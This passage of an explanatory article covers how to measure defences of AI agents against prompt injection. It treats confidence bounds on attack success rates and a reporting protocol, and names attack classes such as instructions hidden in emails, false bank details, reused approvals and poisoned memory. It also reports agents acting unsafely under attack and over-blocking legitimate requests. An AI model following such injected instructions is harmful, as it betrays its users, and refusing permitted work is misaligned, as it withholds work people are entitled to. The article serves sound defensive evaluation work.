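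Shaw also gave each model ten trivial tasks to find out whether it could use tools at all. Three models completed all ten. A fourth, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, completed none, and Shaw reports its security as "unmeasurable" instead of crediting it with a low ASR. Gemma 4 12B passed the same check, although the original benchmark had classed it as unable to use tools. Shaw audited only one benchmark, so it is unclear how common such faults are.

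Even in a sound harness, some runs end without testing the attack, and testers need a separate category for them. The single inconclusive result in Liu's table is an example. The attack reuses an approval, so a legitimate action must first go ahead with that approval. A policy of declining every risky request blocks that first action, so the reuse is never tested, and Liu does not count the result as a successful defence. BLINDSPOT similarly marks a run as indeterminate if, for instance, the file-sharing service breaks down before the agent can act.

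A broken component can also hide what a defence can do. PRISM's scanner uses text rules and, for some cases, a language model. In Li's default run no model was available, and the scanner got 15 of 30 cases right, the same number as the rules alone. With prepared answers in place of the model, it got 26 right. The prepared answers don't show how well a real model would perform, but they do show that the default run had not tested that part of the scanner. Li could tell because the harness records which method decided each case.

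A test can run perfectly and still give the defence nothing to stop. When Liu ran attacks on gpt-6.1-sol in AgentDojo, the planted text reached the model in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never tried to do what the attacker wanted. The gateway and HCP had no harmful calls to block, so their miss rates on this model are undefined. With a DeepSeek model, four attacks succeeded when no checks were in place, and the gateway and HCP blocked all ten harmful calls that reached them. Ten calls is a small sample, but they are the only part of this experiment that tests whether the systems stop attacks.

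### How much zero successes prove

Suppose a harness works, all the attacks are possible, and none of 50 succeeds. If the true ASR is *p* and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The usual one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

The defence could therefore still let through about one attack in 17.

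Now suppose the 50 attacks are ten rewordings each of five basic attacks, and that all the rewordings of an attack succeed or fail together. Someone who has seen the result for one wording learns nothing from the other nine. There are really only five results, and the bound becomes

1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%

Most attack sets fall between these extremes, because rewording an attack sometimes changes the result. A common approximation for the number of independent cases is the total number of cases divided by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 50 attacks are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the bound is about 28%.

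Dependence between cases can greatly raise the upper bound on the attack success rate for public benchmarks. If none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeds against a defence and the cases are independent, the bound is 0.5%. But the cases share 27 attacker goals, and if an attack's success depends only on its goal, the bound is 10.5%. If all the attacks also use the same template, there may be fewer than 27 independent cases.

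One of Liu's own figures has this problem. In a further test on 24 AgentDojo tasks, none of three models attempted the attacker's goal in any of 209 conclusive results, and Liu gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the attempt rate. But Liu ran each task with each model under three configurations, so the results aren't all from different tasks. If the task alone decided the outcome, there would be only 24 independent results, and the same method would give a bound of 14%. The right bound is probably between the two, since different models can respond differently to the same task. Liu calls the 1.8% "nominal" and, in an earlier experiment, treats the task as the unit of analysis.

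When some attacks succeed and others fail, testers can use the cluster bootstrap to calculate a 95% confidence interval. Chen and colleagues use it for the false-positive rate, or how often detectors raise false alarms about changes to an agent's files. They ran 20 harmless scenarios three times each, for a total of 60 runs. The procedure draws 20 scenarios at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all three runs of each scenario it draws. It calculates the false-positive rate for that draw, then repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates form that interval.

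The detector AIDE, which checks whether files have changed, raised a false alarm in 32 of the 60 runs (53%). If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 41% to 65%. Chen and colleagues resampled whole scenarios instead and got 33% to 73%, about as wide as the interval from 20 independent runs. Repeating each scenario three times therefore added very little information about how AIDE would do on new scenarios. Grouping hardly affects their attack results, because the 55 attack runs fall into 52 groups.

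The bootstrap fails when every result is the same. Another detector, STIDE, flagged all 55 attacks, so every draw gives 100% and the interval has no width. For such cases, Chen and colleagues add a Wilson interval, a standard formula that still works at 0% and 100%. They apply it to groups, and for 52 out of 52 it runs from about 93% to 100%.

Testers also have to decide which attacks to group together. They should do this before the run, because splitting related attacks into many groups can make the results look more precise than they are. Attacks that share a goal, a mechanism and a template probably belong in one group, even if a language model has reworded them. When the right grouping is unclear, testers can report the interval under both a fine and a coarse grouping.

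### A protocol for reporting both kinds

The order of the following steps matters, because a team that has seen its results can easily justify changing what it meant to test.

1. Freeze the defence, including its prompts, settings and model versions. For the first AgentDojo experiment, Liu also froze the test plan and the choice of tasks, and the test program refused to start if any frozen file had changed.
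2. Declare the source of the categories and the cases in each set. The six questions about independence cover most of what readers need, and the groups of related attacks belong here too.
3. List the exclusions and the reason for each. A coverage report can show what remains. Five of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested can judge only attacks that produce a certain kind of file write, which 23 of the 55 attacks do. One of the five caught 15 of those 23 (65%), but that is only 27% of all 55. Chen and colleagues report the other 32 as uncovered, so that readers can see both limits.
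4. Run both sets on the same frozen version, with and without the defence. If real attackers can retry, the team should add an adaptive test.
5. Report each class separately, with its interval, its inconclusive runs and the false positives. STIDE's perfect detection rate looks much less impressive beside its false alarms in 58 of 60 harmless runs. BLINDSPOT makes this comparison easier by pairing attacks with closely matched requests that the agent should carry out. Claude Opus 4.6 did something unsafe in 4% of the attacks but completed only 74% of the matched requests, while Llama-3.3-70B had rates of 7% and 98%.
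6. Relabel a set as tuning data as soon as it has led to a change in the defence. This applies to outside sets as much as to the team's own.

The main table of such a report for the payment assistant might look like this. The numbers are invented, and the intervals are for the share of outside groups with at least one failure.

| What the team tested | Failures on its own tests | Outside cases | Outside groups with a failure | 95% interval |
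|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in emails | 0 of 24 | 60 in 20 groups | 1 of 20 | 1% to 24% |
| False bank details | 0 of 6 | 30 in 10 groups | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Reused approvals | 0 of 12 | None | Not tested | None |
| Poisoned memory | Excluded, as the assistant has no memory | Excluded | Excluded | None |
| Ordinary payments wrongly blocked | 0 of 25 | 30 in 10 groups | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |

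The team's own tests found no faults, but the outside cases show that false bank details are a weakness and that the gate blocks some legitimate payments. Nobody outside the team has tested the approvals. If the team now adds a rule that makes the assistant ask its owner before paying a builder at a new account, the 30 outside cases with false bank details become tuning data, because they prompted the rule. The team can keep them as regression tests, but it needs new outside cases to estimate how well the rule works on unseen attacks.
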